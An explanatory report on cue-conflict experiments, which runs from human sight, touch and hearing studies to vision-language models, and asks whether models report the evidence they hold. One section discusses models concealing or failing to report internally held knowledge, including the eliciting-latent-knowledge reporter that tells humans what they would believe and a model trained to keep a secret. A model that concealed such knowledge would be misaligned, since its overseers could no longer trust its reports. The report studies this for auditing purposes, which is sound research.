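# Cue-conflict experiments as a test of whether AI models report the evidence they hold

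## What a conflict between cues can reveal about an observer

In a cue-conflict experiment, researchers give an observer two cues to the same quantity that disagree by a known amount, then use the observer's answer to work out how much each cue influenced it. A cue is a source of information about a quantity or fact, such as an image, a sentence, a sound or a remembered fact. Perception scientists use the method to study how people combine sight, touch and hearing. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to language models and to vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. They hope it can help show whether a model's answers reflect the evidence the model has.

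Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, built a version simple enough to use as an example throughout. An image shows a horizontal line numbered from 0 to 1, with a red marker on it. A sentence also gives the marker's position, either as an exact number or as a range. The model has to state where the marker is. On conflict trials, the two positions differ by 0.05 or 0.10. Suppose the image shows the marker at 0.50 and the sentence puts it at exactly 0.60.

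### Why the cues have to disagree

Take first the case in which both cues give 0.50 and the model answers 0.50. It may have read the ruler and ignored the sentence, or copied the sentence and ignored the ruler, or averaged the two. If the answer is a weighted average, then

answer = w × image + (1 − w) × sentence,

where w is the cue weight of the image, the share of the answer that is due to it. When both values are 0.50, the right-hand side equals 0.50 for every w, so the answer carries no information about w. Move the sentence to 0.60 and each weight predicts a different answer. A model that relies on the image alone answers 0.50, one that relies on the sentence alone answers 0.60, and an answer of 0.58 implies w = (0.60 − 0.58) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.2. (How large w ought to be depends on how reliable each cue is.)

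A single trial can give the wrong weight. If the model places every marker 0.02 too far to the right, its answer becomes 0.60 and the image appears to have no influence. If the sentence says 0.40 instead, the same model answers 0.44, which implies a weight of 0.4 on the image. The two errors cancel when the weights are averaged, which is a good reason to run conflicts in both directions, as Xie and Alanwar did. They estimated w by regression, over 250 trials for each combination of image quality and sentence precision. Even then, an average answer of 0.58 could come from a model that copies the sentence on four trials out of five and reads the ruler on the other.

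Practical tests also fail to show which cue a model relies on when the cues agree. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, asked four open models 2,000 questions about photographs, each with a short document that contained the correct answer. All four scored between 92.5% and 94.2%. When the document instead named a wrong but similar answer, the models gave up between 34.8% and 71.4% of their correct answers in favour of the document's claim. The models at the two ends of that range had both scored about 93% when the cues agreed. A model may not even need the image to score well. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) cites a finding that at least one frontier model answered three quarters of the questions correctly without it.

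A model may favour a particular answer whichever cue supports it. Basavaraj and Chandel controlled for this by pairing their items. If one image shows a dog and its document claims there is a cat, the partner image shows a cat and its document claims there is a dog. A model that answers "cat" both times has agreed with the document once and the image once, so a preference for either source can't explain both answers. Depending on the model, 27.9% to 40.6% of pairs received the same answer twice. A test in only one direction would have counted many of those answers as deference to the text. The equivalent check on the ruler is to swap the two positions and see whether the answer changes.

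### Reading a weight from choices

In perception experiments, observers often compare stimuli instead of giving a number. *A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration* (Ernst, 2006) describes the standard procedure, in which an observer perceives two stimuli in turn and judges which is larger. On the ruler, one stimulus would be the conflicting pair, with the marker at 0.50 and the sentence at 0.60. The other, the comparison, would have both cues at the same position, which the experimenter varies from trial to trial. As that position moves right, the share of trials on which the observer judges the comparison to be further right rises from 0 to 100% along an S-shaped curve.

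The experimenter reads two numbers from that curve. The point of subjective equality is the comparison position at which the share is 50%, where the two stimuli seem equal on average. If it falls at 0.58, the image has a weight of 0.2, as before. The discrimination threshold measures how finely the observer can tell positions apart, and Ernst defines it as the distance from the 50% point to the 84% point. If the curve reaches 84% at 0.61, the threshold is 0.03. Each judgment compares two noisy estimates, so the threshold equals √2 times the standard deviation of one estimate, which is about 0.021 here. Reliability is the inverse of the variance, 1/0.021², or roughly 2,200. By measuring thresholds for each cue alone, the experimenter can predict what the weights should be before running any conflict trials.

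Because models can output a position directly, Xie and Alanwar skipped the comparisons and estimated each cue's reliability from the model's errors on 200 image-only and 200 sentence-only trials at each level of quality.

Many questions, such as whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, have answers that can't be averaged. For these, the usual measure is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally likely. In Basavaraj and Chandel's conflict trials, the model LLaVA-1.6 had average log-odds of 1.31 in favour of the document's claim, which corresponds to odds of about 3.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.79. Log-odds are convenient because the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up, which makes it possible to predict the combined effect of two cues.

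### Four questions about one cue

Suppose now that the model answers 0.60 on every conflict trial. The image has a weight of zero, but we still don't know what happened to the information in it. Did the model receive the marker's position, meaning that the image was present and legible to it? Was the position still present inside the model when it answered? Did the position affect the answer? Did the model report it, either in the answer or in an accompanying explanation?

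The weight a model gives a cue shows only whether the cue affected its answer. Trials with one cue alone help show whether the model could read that cue. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler and left the marker, the models' errors in locating the marker ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 of the line's length. Five of the six models gave the image an average weight of 0.07 or less, but an ideal observer with errors that large would also have given it little weight, between 0.02 and 0.20. The low weights therefore don't show that the models would ignore a cue they could read clearly.

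Testing whether the position is still present requires examining the model's internal states. A vision-language model turns pieces of the image and text into lists of numbers, which each layer then revises. The list for one piece after one layer is called a hidden state. Three tools for studying the model's internals are common in this literature.

A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a model's hidden states, such as whether the marker lies left or right of the middle. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and converts it to a probability. Training the probe doesn't change the model. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may be there in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

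The logit lens needs no trained classifier. It feeds a hidden state from an intermediate layer directly into the model's own output step, which gives the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to ten models shown pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. The colour in the picture overtook the object's usual colour, on average, between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. The lens can miss information, however. In three of the eight models examined in *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), it showed almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer, while trained probes could still tell from the same models' hidden states whether a question contained a false detail.

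Activation patching tests whether information in a model's hidden states affects its answer. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some hidden states from one run into the other, and runs the remaining layers. With the sentence fixed at 0.60, one run could have the marker at 0.50 and the other at 0.30. If states from the 0.30 run shift the answer to the left, the answer depends on something those states carry. If the answer does not change, either the marker has no effect or the researcher patched the wrong place. The second possibility is serious. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the state at only the last position, a common choice for text models, at most 1% of answers flipped from the pictured colour to the usual one. Replacing the states at all positions flipped 60% to 84%.

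### Where the four come apart

These questions would be redundant if their answers always matched. Each pair has at least one documented mismatch.

An observer can take in information and then lose it. Xie and Alanwar point to audio models whose speech-recognition components discard prosody, the melody and stress of a voice, in their late layers. Ernst describes a similar loss in people, who may be unable to access the separate cues once the brain has fused them.

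A cue can also be part of a model's input and make no difference to its behaviour. In one of Xie and Alanwar's experiments, a robot-control model received an instruction on every trial. It completed the instructed task on 98% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. When the researchers changed the instruction in scenes where the arrangement of objects normally identified the task, the model completed the newly instructed task on 0% of trials.

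Information can also be present inside a model without affecting its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. Probes recovered the count from the final-layer hidden states at the objects' positions with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching those states left the model's answer unchanged. The probes did much worse in the middle layers, where patching flipped the answer.

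A model can hold information that it doesn't report. Nguyen and colleagues showed models film clips and asked questions that contained a false detail, such as a blue shirt where the clip has a maroon one. Seven of the eight open models flagged at most 16.2% of the false visual details, although probes on their hidden states separated false questions from true ones with up to 86% accuracy on most of the models. That figure somewhat overstates how much visual information the probes found, because a classifier given only the wording of the questions reached 73%. When the researchers removed whatever the wording could predict, the visual probes still scored about 77% to 81%, excluding one model whose perfect scores looked suspicious.

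Xie and Alanwar note that people explain their choices with reasons that did not cause them, and that a model's written reasoning can likewise omit what decided its answer. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) therefore measures whether a model follows a cue separately from whether it acknowledges the cue. It adds an endorsement of one option to the image or the text of a question and records both the model's choice and its explanation. If the model picks another option, the choice alone doesn't show whether it rejected the endorsement or never registered it.

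Finally, a model can report evidence it never received. *MIRAGE* (2026) documents models that describe an image in detail when there is none, and these descriptions are not noticeably different from those of real images. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence at rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. A fluent account of where the marker sits on the ruler is therefore weak evidence that the model read the ruler. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing.

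### Latent knowledge and held evidence

An auditor usually sees only a model's answers and wants to know whether they express the information the model has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of this problem. Latent knowledge is information a model has that its ordinary answers may not express. The paper imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the system may predict a reassuring picture precisely because its internal model of events includes the tampering. Its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault, using scenes that humans can judge correctly. One possible reporter translates what the system has worked out, while another computes what a human would believe after watching the video. The two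 give identical answers on the training scenes, which are in effect trials with agreeing cues, and differ only when the video is misleading. The experimenter in the ruler experiment has a great advantage over the vault's owner, because the experimenter set both positions and so knows exactly what the model could have reported.

Outside such a controlled setting, the ambiguity is hard to resolve from a model's answers alone. Dingeto (2026) observes in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that a wrong output may look the same whether the model is concealing the right answer or lacks it. Access to the model's internals helps. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to keep a secret, and an auditor model identified the secret more often when it had readouts from interpretability tools than when it had only prompts and responses.

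This report uses "held evidence" to mean information that we can recover from a model, by asking another question or examining its internal states, and can show affects its behaviour. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on a model's hidden states to judge whether a candidate answer was correct. On 9% of their questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced that answer in any of 1,000 attempts. This shows that the information can be recovered, but leaves open whether anything in the model uses it.

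A probe is trained separately from the model, and it will use whatever predicts the label. This may be the wording of a question, as Nguyen and colleagues' control showed, or leftover information that no later layer uses, as in the final layers of Huang and Chang's counting model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. A more direct check is to delete the information that a probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises work of this kind, which found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task.

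Dingeto's study tests whether a model's internal signal for the correct option influences its answer. It finds the signal in the hidden states that shows which of several options the model recognises as correct, then adds that signal to the states of a wrong option. The model switched to the wrong option on 18.9% of trials, compared with 0.5% for random signals of the same size. The signal therefore influences answers, though on most trials something else outweighed it.

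Held evidence must affect some behaviour, but not necessarily the original answer; otherwise evidence missing from an answer could never count as held. Suppose a model answers 0.60 whenever the sentence gives that value. When asked to ignore the sentence and locate the marker in the picture, it answers 0.50, and this second answer changes to match when the experimenter moves the marker. The marker's position is then recoverable and affects behaviour. However, if the model sees the image again with the second question, its answer shows only what it can extract from the picture, and patching would be needed to test whether the position was present during the first answer. Holding the evidence would not by itself make the answer of 0.60 a lie, since the model may have been right to prefer the sentence or may have been instructed to.

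## How people weight cues by their reliability

An observer who answers 0.60 when the marker stands at 0.50 may still have weighed the evidence well, if the sentence is a much more reliable cue than the marker. Perception researchers judge this with a statistical rule that gives the best weight for each cue and predicts how much precision an observer gains by using both. People have come close to following this rule in experiments on sight, touch and hearing.

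### The minimum-variance rule

Suppose that the image and the sentence each give an estimate of the marker's position. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, and their errors are independent and Gaussian. The image's estimate has variance σ₁², and the sentence's estimate has variance σ₂².

A weighted average of the two is also right on average, whatever the weights, provided that they sum to one. The weights do change the variance. Multiplying an estimate by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent estimates add, so for the combined answer

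variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped parabola. Maloney, in *Cue Integration*, places some simple strategies on the curve. An observer who relies only on the sentence has w = 0 and a variance of σ₂², and one who relies only on the image has w = 1 and a variance of σ₁². The curve slopes down at w = 0 and up at w = 1, so its lowest point lies between them and is lower than either end. The slope is 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂², and setting it to zero gives

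w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. Putting this w back into the variance gives

1/variance = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²,

so the reliability of the combined answer is the sum of the two single reliabilities. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, trace the rule to a 1937 paper by the statistician William Cochran. When the errors are Gaussian and independent, no other unbiased way of combining the cues has a lower variance.

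Suppose the sentence in the ruler example gives a range centred on 0.60 instead of an exact figure, and the observer's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.04 from the image alone and 0.02 from the sentence alone. The reliabilities are then 625 and 2,500, so the image should get a weight of 0.2 and the answers should average 0.58. The combined reliability is 3,125, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.018.

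The rule predicts both the mean of the answers and their scatter, and an observer's answers can match one prediction but not the other. The observer described earlier, whose answers centred on 0.58 with a standard deviation of about 0.021, has the right mean but too much scatter, slightly more than if the observer had used the sentence alone. Researchers check the scatter as well as the mean because some rival rules predict the same mean.

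Combining two cues reduces the standard deviation by at most 29% (a factor of √2) relative to the better cue, and only when the two are equally reliable. If one cue's standard deviation is twice the other's, as on the ruler, the reduction is 11%. If it is four times the other's, the reduction is 3%.

### Judging a ridge by sight and touch

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested both predictions in an experiment published in 2002, which Ernst later reviewed. Four people judged the height of a raised bar by sight, touch or both. They saw the bar in a mirror through stereo glasses, as a three-dimensional pattern of random dots. Behind the mirror, two motorised devices pushed back against the index finger and thumb to simulate gripping the bar. A computer controlled the seen and felt heights separately, so the experimenters could make them differ.

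They made vision less reliable by randomly shifting the dots in depth. The range of the shifts was 0%, 67%, 133% or 200% of the 3 cm step between the bar and its background. Touch stayed the same throughout.

In the single-cue trials, observers either saw or felt two bars in turn and judged which was taller. One bar was always 55 mm high. The discrimination threshold for touch was about 0.085 of the 55 mm height, or 4.7 mm. The threshold for vision, measured at each noise level, rose from 0.04 (2.2 mm) without noise to 0.2 (11 mm) at the highest level.

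These thresholds are enough to predict the weights. They can replace the standard deviations in the formula, because the factor of √2 between the two cancels:

visual weight = (touch threshold)² / ((touch threshold)² + (visual threshold)²).

Without noise, this gives 0.085² / (0.085² + 0.04²), or 0.82. At the highest noise level it gives 0.085² / (0.085² + 0.2²), or 0.15. These thresholds are rounded, and Ernst gives the predictions as 0.78 and 0.16, with 0.75 and 0.48 for the two levels between. The prediction has no free parameters, so the experimenters could not adjust anything afterwards to improve the fit.

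The next trials used both cues. In one of the two bars, the seen and felt heights differed by 0, 3 or 6 mm in either direction, and their average was always 55 mm. The other bar, the comparison, had equal seen and felt heights. The table shows where the point of subjective equality should fall when the seen height is 58 mm and the felt height is 52 mm.

| Visual noise | Predicted visual weight | Predicted point of subjective equality |
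|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 56.7 mm |
| 67% | 0.75 | 56.5 mm |
| 133% | 0.48 | 54.9 mm |
| 200% | 0.16 | 53.0 mm |

The observed weights followed the predicted ones closely. Without noise, the bar that observers judged equal was close to the seen height. As the noise increased, the height they judged equal moved smoothly towards the felt height, and was close to it at 200% noise. The experimenters gave no feedback, and when they questioned the observers afterwards, none had noticed a conflict.

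The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers can't have used one fixed set of weights. They adjusted the weights during the one second that each bar appeared. They could have done this without calculating a variance. Suppose that many neurons each respond most strongly to a particular height. A clear image produces a narrow peak of activity across them, and a noisy image produces a broad one. Multiplying the visual pattern by the touch pattern produces a peak nearer to the narrower of the two, as the formula requires. Landy and colleagues note that the brain may represent reliability only implicitly, in the activity of a population of neurons. A language model could in principle do something similar, so failing to find an explicit measure of reliability inside one would not show that it ignores reliability.

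The thresholds for the combined cues were also close to the predictions, but most noise levels tested this only weakly. Without noise, the combined threshold predicted from the rounded figures is 0.036, against 0.04 for vision alone. At 200% noise it is 0.078, against 0.085 for touch alone. The predicted improvement is large only at 133% noise, where the two cues were almost equally reliable and the threshold should fall from 0.085 to about 0.061. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, points out that the case for a gain in precision therefore depends on this one condition, for which the 2002 paper reported no statistical test.

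### Blurred lights and clicks

A second well-known experiment concerns ventriloquism, in which a voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth. Researchers had usually explained the illusion by saying that vision captures sound. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, asked whether it might instead result from the ordinary weighting of two cues, with vision far more precise than hearing.

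Observers located brief blobs of light and brief clicks on a wide screen. The clicks came from two loudspeakers, and a small difference in arrival time between the ears set their apparent position. The experimenters blurred the light to make it harder to locate. For the observer whose results they describe in most detail, the blobs were 4°, 32° or 64° wide. When this observer judged each cue alone, the standard deviation of the judgments was about 1° for the smallest blob and 20° for the largest. It was about 6° for the click, similar to that for the middle blob.

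With these figures, the formula gives vision a weight of 36 / (36 + 1), or 0.97, for the smallest blob and 36 / (36 + 400), or 0.08, for the largest. The weight should be about a half for the middle blob. On conflict trials, the experimenters moved the light up to 5° to one side of centre and the click the same distance to the other. When the light is 5° to the right and the click 5° to the left, the pair should seem to lie 4.7° to the right for the smallest blob, near the centre for the middle one and 4.2° to the left for the largest.

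The results matched this pattern. Burr and Alais (2006) report in *Combining visual and auditory information*, their later account of the experiment, that the apparent position was at the light with the smallest blob, about halfway between the light and the click with the middle blob, and almost at the click with the largest. This reversal is hard to explain if vision simply overrides hearing. It rarely occurs in daily life because people normally locate sounds about six times as precisely as these clicks allowed, and see far more sharply than a 64° blur.

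Alais and Burr measured the scatter in six observers' judgments, using for each observer the blob they located about as well as the click. Combining the cues reduced the threshold by an average factor of 1.425 compared with the single cues, close to the predicted 1.414. The group's improvement over the better single cue was statistically significant, but individual results were noisy, and by a later count only one of the six observers improved significantly.

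In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 36 people, after registering their methods in advance. They adjusted the blur for each person so that the light and the click were about equally reliable, which makes the predicted gain in precision as large as possible. The scatter fell as predicted, significantly so in 24 of the 36. But people gave vision more weight than its measured reliability justified, significantly so in 20 of them. This is an example of integration bias, which means giving one kind of cue more or less weight than its measured reliability explains.

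The scatter can look right when the weights are wrong, partly because the parabola is almost flat near its lowest point. With two equally reliable cues, giving vision a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 increases the standard deviation by only 2%, which is very hard to detect. The resulting shift in the mean is much easier to see.

Meijer and colleagues offer several explanations for the extra weight on vision. People may carry over a lifelong expectation that vision is better for locating things, or a click may sharpen attention and so make the light easier to locate than it was alone. They favour the explanation that people were sometimes unsure whether the light and the click came from one event, and then reported where they saw the light. Thirteen participants said they had occasionally noticed a separation between the two, but the other 23 also gave vision too much weight. Training may also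 matter, since Alais and Burr had trained their observers extensively on locating the clicks and told them to imagine a ball hitting the screen.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas hold only under certain conditions, and Scarfe complains that experimenters often take these for granted. A vision-language model could violate any of them, so a weight that differs from the prediction may result from a violated condition rather than a failure to use the evidence.

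Cues must give estimates in the same units before they can be averaged. Landy and colleagues give the example of a sound, which the ears locate relative to the head, and a light, which the eyes locate relative to the direction of gaze. The brain has to convert one of these positions before it can average them. On the ruler, the sentence gives a position on the scale from 0 to 1, while the image shows a marker at some distance across the picture. If the line starts a quarter of the way across and the model reports the marker's distance from the picture's edge, that number can't be meaningfully averaged with the sentence's. Image-only trials would reveal the problem, because the answers would follow the picture's width instead of the printed scale.

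Each cue must also be right on average. A precise cue can be consistently wrong, in which case weighting by reliability makes the answer more precise but less accurate. Bias can also make a cue appear to have no weight when it does, as the ruler example showed. Scarfe calculates that if an experimenter shifts one cue by Δ, a bias of −Δ × (σ₂² / σ₁²) in the other cue cancels the effect, where σ₁² is the variance of the shifted cue and σ₂² that of the biased one. On the ruler, the image is 0.10 to the left of the sentence and has four times the sentence's variance, so reading the sentence 0.025 too far to the right is enough to hide the image's weight.

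Human experiments avoid some of these errors by having people compare two stimuli. Landy and colleagues describe how an unnoticed extra cue, or a prior expectation that surfaces are flat, can make everything look flatter. Such an influence affects both stimuli equally, so the point of subjective equality doesn't change. A model that outputs a position directly lacks this protection. If its answers tend to fall near 0.5, that tendency directly affects the estimated weight, so the experimenter has to measure it on trials with one cue and trials where the cues agree.

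Independent noise is harder to check. Suppose that the errors from the two cues have a correlation of ρ. Minimising the variance again gives

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With the ruler's standard deviations of 0.04 for the image and 0.02 for the sentence, the best weight for the image falls from 0.2 when the errors are independent to 0.125 when their correlation ρ is 0.25, and to zero when ρ is 0.5. At higher correlations the weight becomes negative, and Ernst also notes that this can happen. In a model, the image and the sentence pass through many of the same layers and end in the same output step, so shared errors are quite likely. An experimenter who assumed independence could then conclude that the model was neglecting the image when it was giving the best possible answer. The experimenter can roughly check for shared errors by presenting the same positions through each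 cue separately and correlating the errors.

In people, noise is the scatter of judgments when the same stimulus appears repeatedly, but models may need a different definition. A model that always chooses its most probable output gives the same answer every time, so both cues would appear perfectly reliable. The experimenter can instead measure errors across many positions, but this counts any bias that varies with position as noise. The noise also may not be Gaussian. A sentence that places the marker between 0.55 and 0.65 rules out 0.50, whereas a Gaussian would only make it unlikely. If the model takes the range literally, the best answer is no longer an average with fixed weights.

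The scale must be linear, so that equal steps in position produce equal steps in the estimate. Human perceptual scales are not linear in general, so experimenters usually keep to a narrow range where a straight line is a good approximation. Models may also round their answers. If a model rounds to the nearest tenth, a combined estimate of 0.58 becomes 0.60, and the image's weight of 0.2 is measured as zero. Plotting single-cue answers against the true positions would show both curvature and rounding.

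Finally, the conflict must be small, because an observer may reasonably discard a cue when the conflict is large. Scarfe cites a recommendation of 1 to 1.5 discrimination thresholds, and no more than 2. The largest conflict between sight and touch, 6 mm, was about 1.3 times the threshold for touch. For a model, the right size depends heavily on how the sentence states the position. A model that can copy "0.60" from a sentence without error has a threshold of almost zero for that cue, so any visible conflict is many times the threshold. The formula also gives the image almost no weight, so a model that answered 0.60 would be following the rule. A sentence that gives a range is a better test, because the formula then gives the image some weight.

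## What a test of optimality can and cannot show

Ernst and Banks found that people's weights for sight and touch closely followed the formula. An observer who never combines the two cues can produce exactly the same weights, so this match alone doesn't show that those people averaged the cues.

### Three rules for using two cues

Suppose one cue reads 4 and another reads 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. An observer who averages them gives each a weight of one half, because they are equally reliable. The observer's answers centre on 5 with a standard deviation of 1/√2, or 0.71.

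Another observer always uses the better cue and ignores the other. Neither cue is better here, so this observer settles on one, and its answers centre on 4 or on 6 with a standard deviation of 1.

A third observer switches, using one cue on some trials and the other on the rest. If each cue gets half the trials, the answers again centre on 5. They are more scattered, though, because they jump between the cues. When the observer uses the first cue on a share p of the trials and the cues differ by d,

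variance = pσ₁² + (1 − p)σ₂² + p(1 − p)d².

The first two terms come from the noise in each cue, and the last comes from the jumping. Here they add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.41, twice that of averaging. The table also includes a case where the second cue is twice as noisy as the first.

| Rule | Mean, equal noise | Standard deviation, equal noise | Mean, second cue twice as noisy | Standard deviation, second cue twice as noisy |
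|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 5 | 0.71 | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| Always using the better cue | 4 or 6 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Switching | 5 | 1.41 | 4.4 | 1.50 |

With unequal noise, averaging gives the first cue a weight of 0.8, and the switching observer in the table uses that cue on 80% of trials. Averaging and switching have the same mean whenever a cue's weight equals the share of trials on which it is used, so the mean alone can't distinguish them. Always using the better cue gives a different mean, but its scatter gets close to that of averaging as the cues become less equal in noise.

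Plotting the answers may not reveal switching either, because two bell curves of equal height merge into a single broad hump when their centres are two standard deviations apart.

This is why a tutorial that Scarfe quotes calls the reduction in scatter the "essential prediction" of optimal integration. When the cues agree, an observer who switches between them in proportion to their weights has exactly twice the variance of one who averages them with the same weights, and is never more precise than one who uses only the better cue.

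As the ruler example showed, a small bias in one cue can hide the shift in the mean that averaging predicts. It can also produce such a shift when the observer isn't averaging. An observer who uses only the cue at 4, but reads it one unit too high, gives answers that centre on 5 and so appears to average. Running the conflict in both directions reveals a constant bias like this, because the answers stay one unit above the same cue each time.

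### How often an experiment can separate the rules

Scarfe simulated 874,800 experiments in which every observer averaged the cues exactly according to the formula. He counted how often a standard statistical test distinguished the results from the other two rules' predictions. One cue always had a standard deviation of 4.86 mm, roughly that of touch in Ernst and Banks's study, and the other was between one and four times as noisy. The experiments had 4 to 30 observers, who made 90 to 495 judgments for each curve, and the conflicts were 0, 3 or 6 mm.

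The tutorial recommends about 150 trials per curve and a noise ratio of no more than 2. In simulated experiments with 150 trials, a ratio of 2 and four observers, as in Ernst and Banks's study, every observer was averaging, but the scatter ruled out always using the better cue only about 25% of the time. Switching was much easier to rule out by its scatter, and four observers were usually enough unless each made only 90 judgments per curve.

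The means gave a better chance of excluding the better-cue rule if the conflict was large. A 6 mm conflict worked well at noise ratios up to 2, except with the fewest trials. With a 3 mm conflict and a ratio of 3 or more, the test did no better than with no conflict. With no conflict, it still reported a difference in about 12% of experiments with four observers, more than double the nominal 5%. Real experiments probably do worse than the simulated ones, because the simulated observers had no biases, never lost concentration and received independent noise from each cue.

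In that study, the thresholds distinguish averaging from always using the better cue only at 133% visual noise. But the weights add to the case for averaging, because each rival rule fails on a different measure. In the condition without visual noise, with a seen height of 58 mm and a felt height of 52 mm, always using the better cue would put the point of subjective equality at 58 mm. Averaging would put it at 56.7 mm, and the observed weights were close to those for averaging. Switching between the cues could explain the weights, but it would raise the threshold in this condition to about 0.051, and the measured threshold was close to vision's 0.04.

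Researchers often use R² to judge how well predictions fit results. It measures how well a straight line describes the relation between predicted and observed values. In further simulations, Scarfe compared observers who followed one rule with the predictions of the other. The typical R² rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 with enough data, whether or not the prediction came from the right rule. With four observers, the R² values for the right and wrong rules overlapped almost completely. Three published studies that had concluded in favour of optimal integration had a median R² of 0.53. A high R² doesn't require accurate predictions, because R² would be 1 if every observed value were half the predicted one.

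A mistake in the single-cue trials can distort the test. Some experimenters measure one cue while the other remains present and signals no change. If the observer combines the two, each change in the measured cue has less effect than the experimenter intended, and the cue looks noisier than it is. Scarfe shows that the measured noise ratio is then the cube of the true one. If the true ratio is 2, the experimenter measures 8 and predicts a weight of 0.98 for the better cue. An observer who correctly gives that cue a weight of 0.8 will seem to give it too little. The same could happen with a vision-language model if the "image-only" prompt still contained a sentence placing the marker near the middle of the line.

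### Experiments that compare rival rules

Researchers are more likely to detect a fall in scatter if they make the cues equally reliable, as Meijer and colleagues did for lights and clicks. The fall they measured is hard to explain by people switching between cues. They also point out that weights are a more sensitive test, but that measuring them requires a conflict between the cues, which may make people doubt that the two belong together.

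*Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) shows how much a conflict helps. Its 34 participants held disks edge-on between finger and thumb, without seeing them, and judged which of two was larger. The distance between the finger and thumb is one cue to a disk's size. The curvature of the disk's edge provides two more, because the edge dents the skin of both the finger and the thumb. Allen and Goldreich compared three rules for judging size: using only the best cue, averaging the cues equally, and weighting them by reliability.

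They first tested their analysis on simulated participants whose decision rule they knew. With ordinary round disks, the analysis correctly identified only 445 of 1,000 best-cue users and misclassified 516 as weighted averagers. With oval objects, whose width and curvature implied different sizes, it correctly identified 843 of the best-cue users and 870 of 1,000 weighted averagers.

The results from real participants followed the same pattern. In two experiments with round disks, the analysis classified 8 of 12 and 8 of 11 people as weighted averagers, with an average confidence of 0.56 and 0.61. In the third experiment, which included the oval objects, it classified 10 of 11 that way with a confidence of 0.98. Only the third experiment is strong evidence, and it favours weighted averaging over two rivals but not over switching, which Allen and Goldreich did not test.

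*Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* (2023) did test it, by fitting each participant's probability of switching instead of integrating, and concluded from an average of about 0.2 that people mostly integrate. Even occasional switching makes responses noticeably more variable, though. If the observer with cues at 4 and 6 averages them on 80% of trials and switches on the rest, the mean remains 5 but the standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

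Different people may also follow different rules. Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025), in *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, asked 944 people to judge the emotions of characters in video clips. Some saw only the character, some only the background and some both. When the researchers used group averages to predict ratings of the full scene, weighting the two cues equally worked at least as well as weighting them by reliability. In a further experiment, 124 people rated all three versions, so the researchers could predict each person's ratings of the full scene from that person's own ratings of the two cues. Reliability weighting then did slightly better overall (a correlation of 0.596 against 0.589), but equal weighting still predicted some people's ratings best. A group average can therefore suggest a rule that many members of the group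 don't follow. Similarly, averaging a model's answers over many kinds of prompt can suggest a rule that the model doesn't follow for many of them.

### The dispute over whether people are optimal

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) collects suboptimal results from eight classes of perceptual task to counter the common claim that human perception is close to optimal. In some studies of cue combination, people use both cues but weight them wrongly, for example by relying too much on hearing when they judge timing. In others, people do no better with two cues than with one. Children generally fall short of the optimum until about age ten. Rahnev and Denison suspect that researchers underreport such results because they usually expect to find optimal behaviour.

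In some later experiments, combining cues helped, but by less than the formula predicts. *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* (Arnold, Petrie and colleagues, 2019) found this when people used sight and sound to judge rate and location. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), 24 of 30 people judged weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with their better single cue, but the group's scatter was still significantly larger than the optimal prediction.

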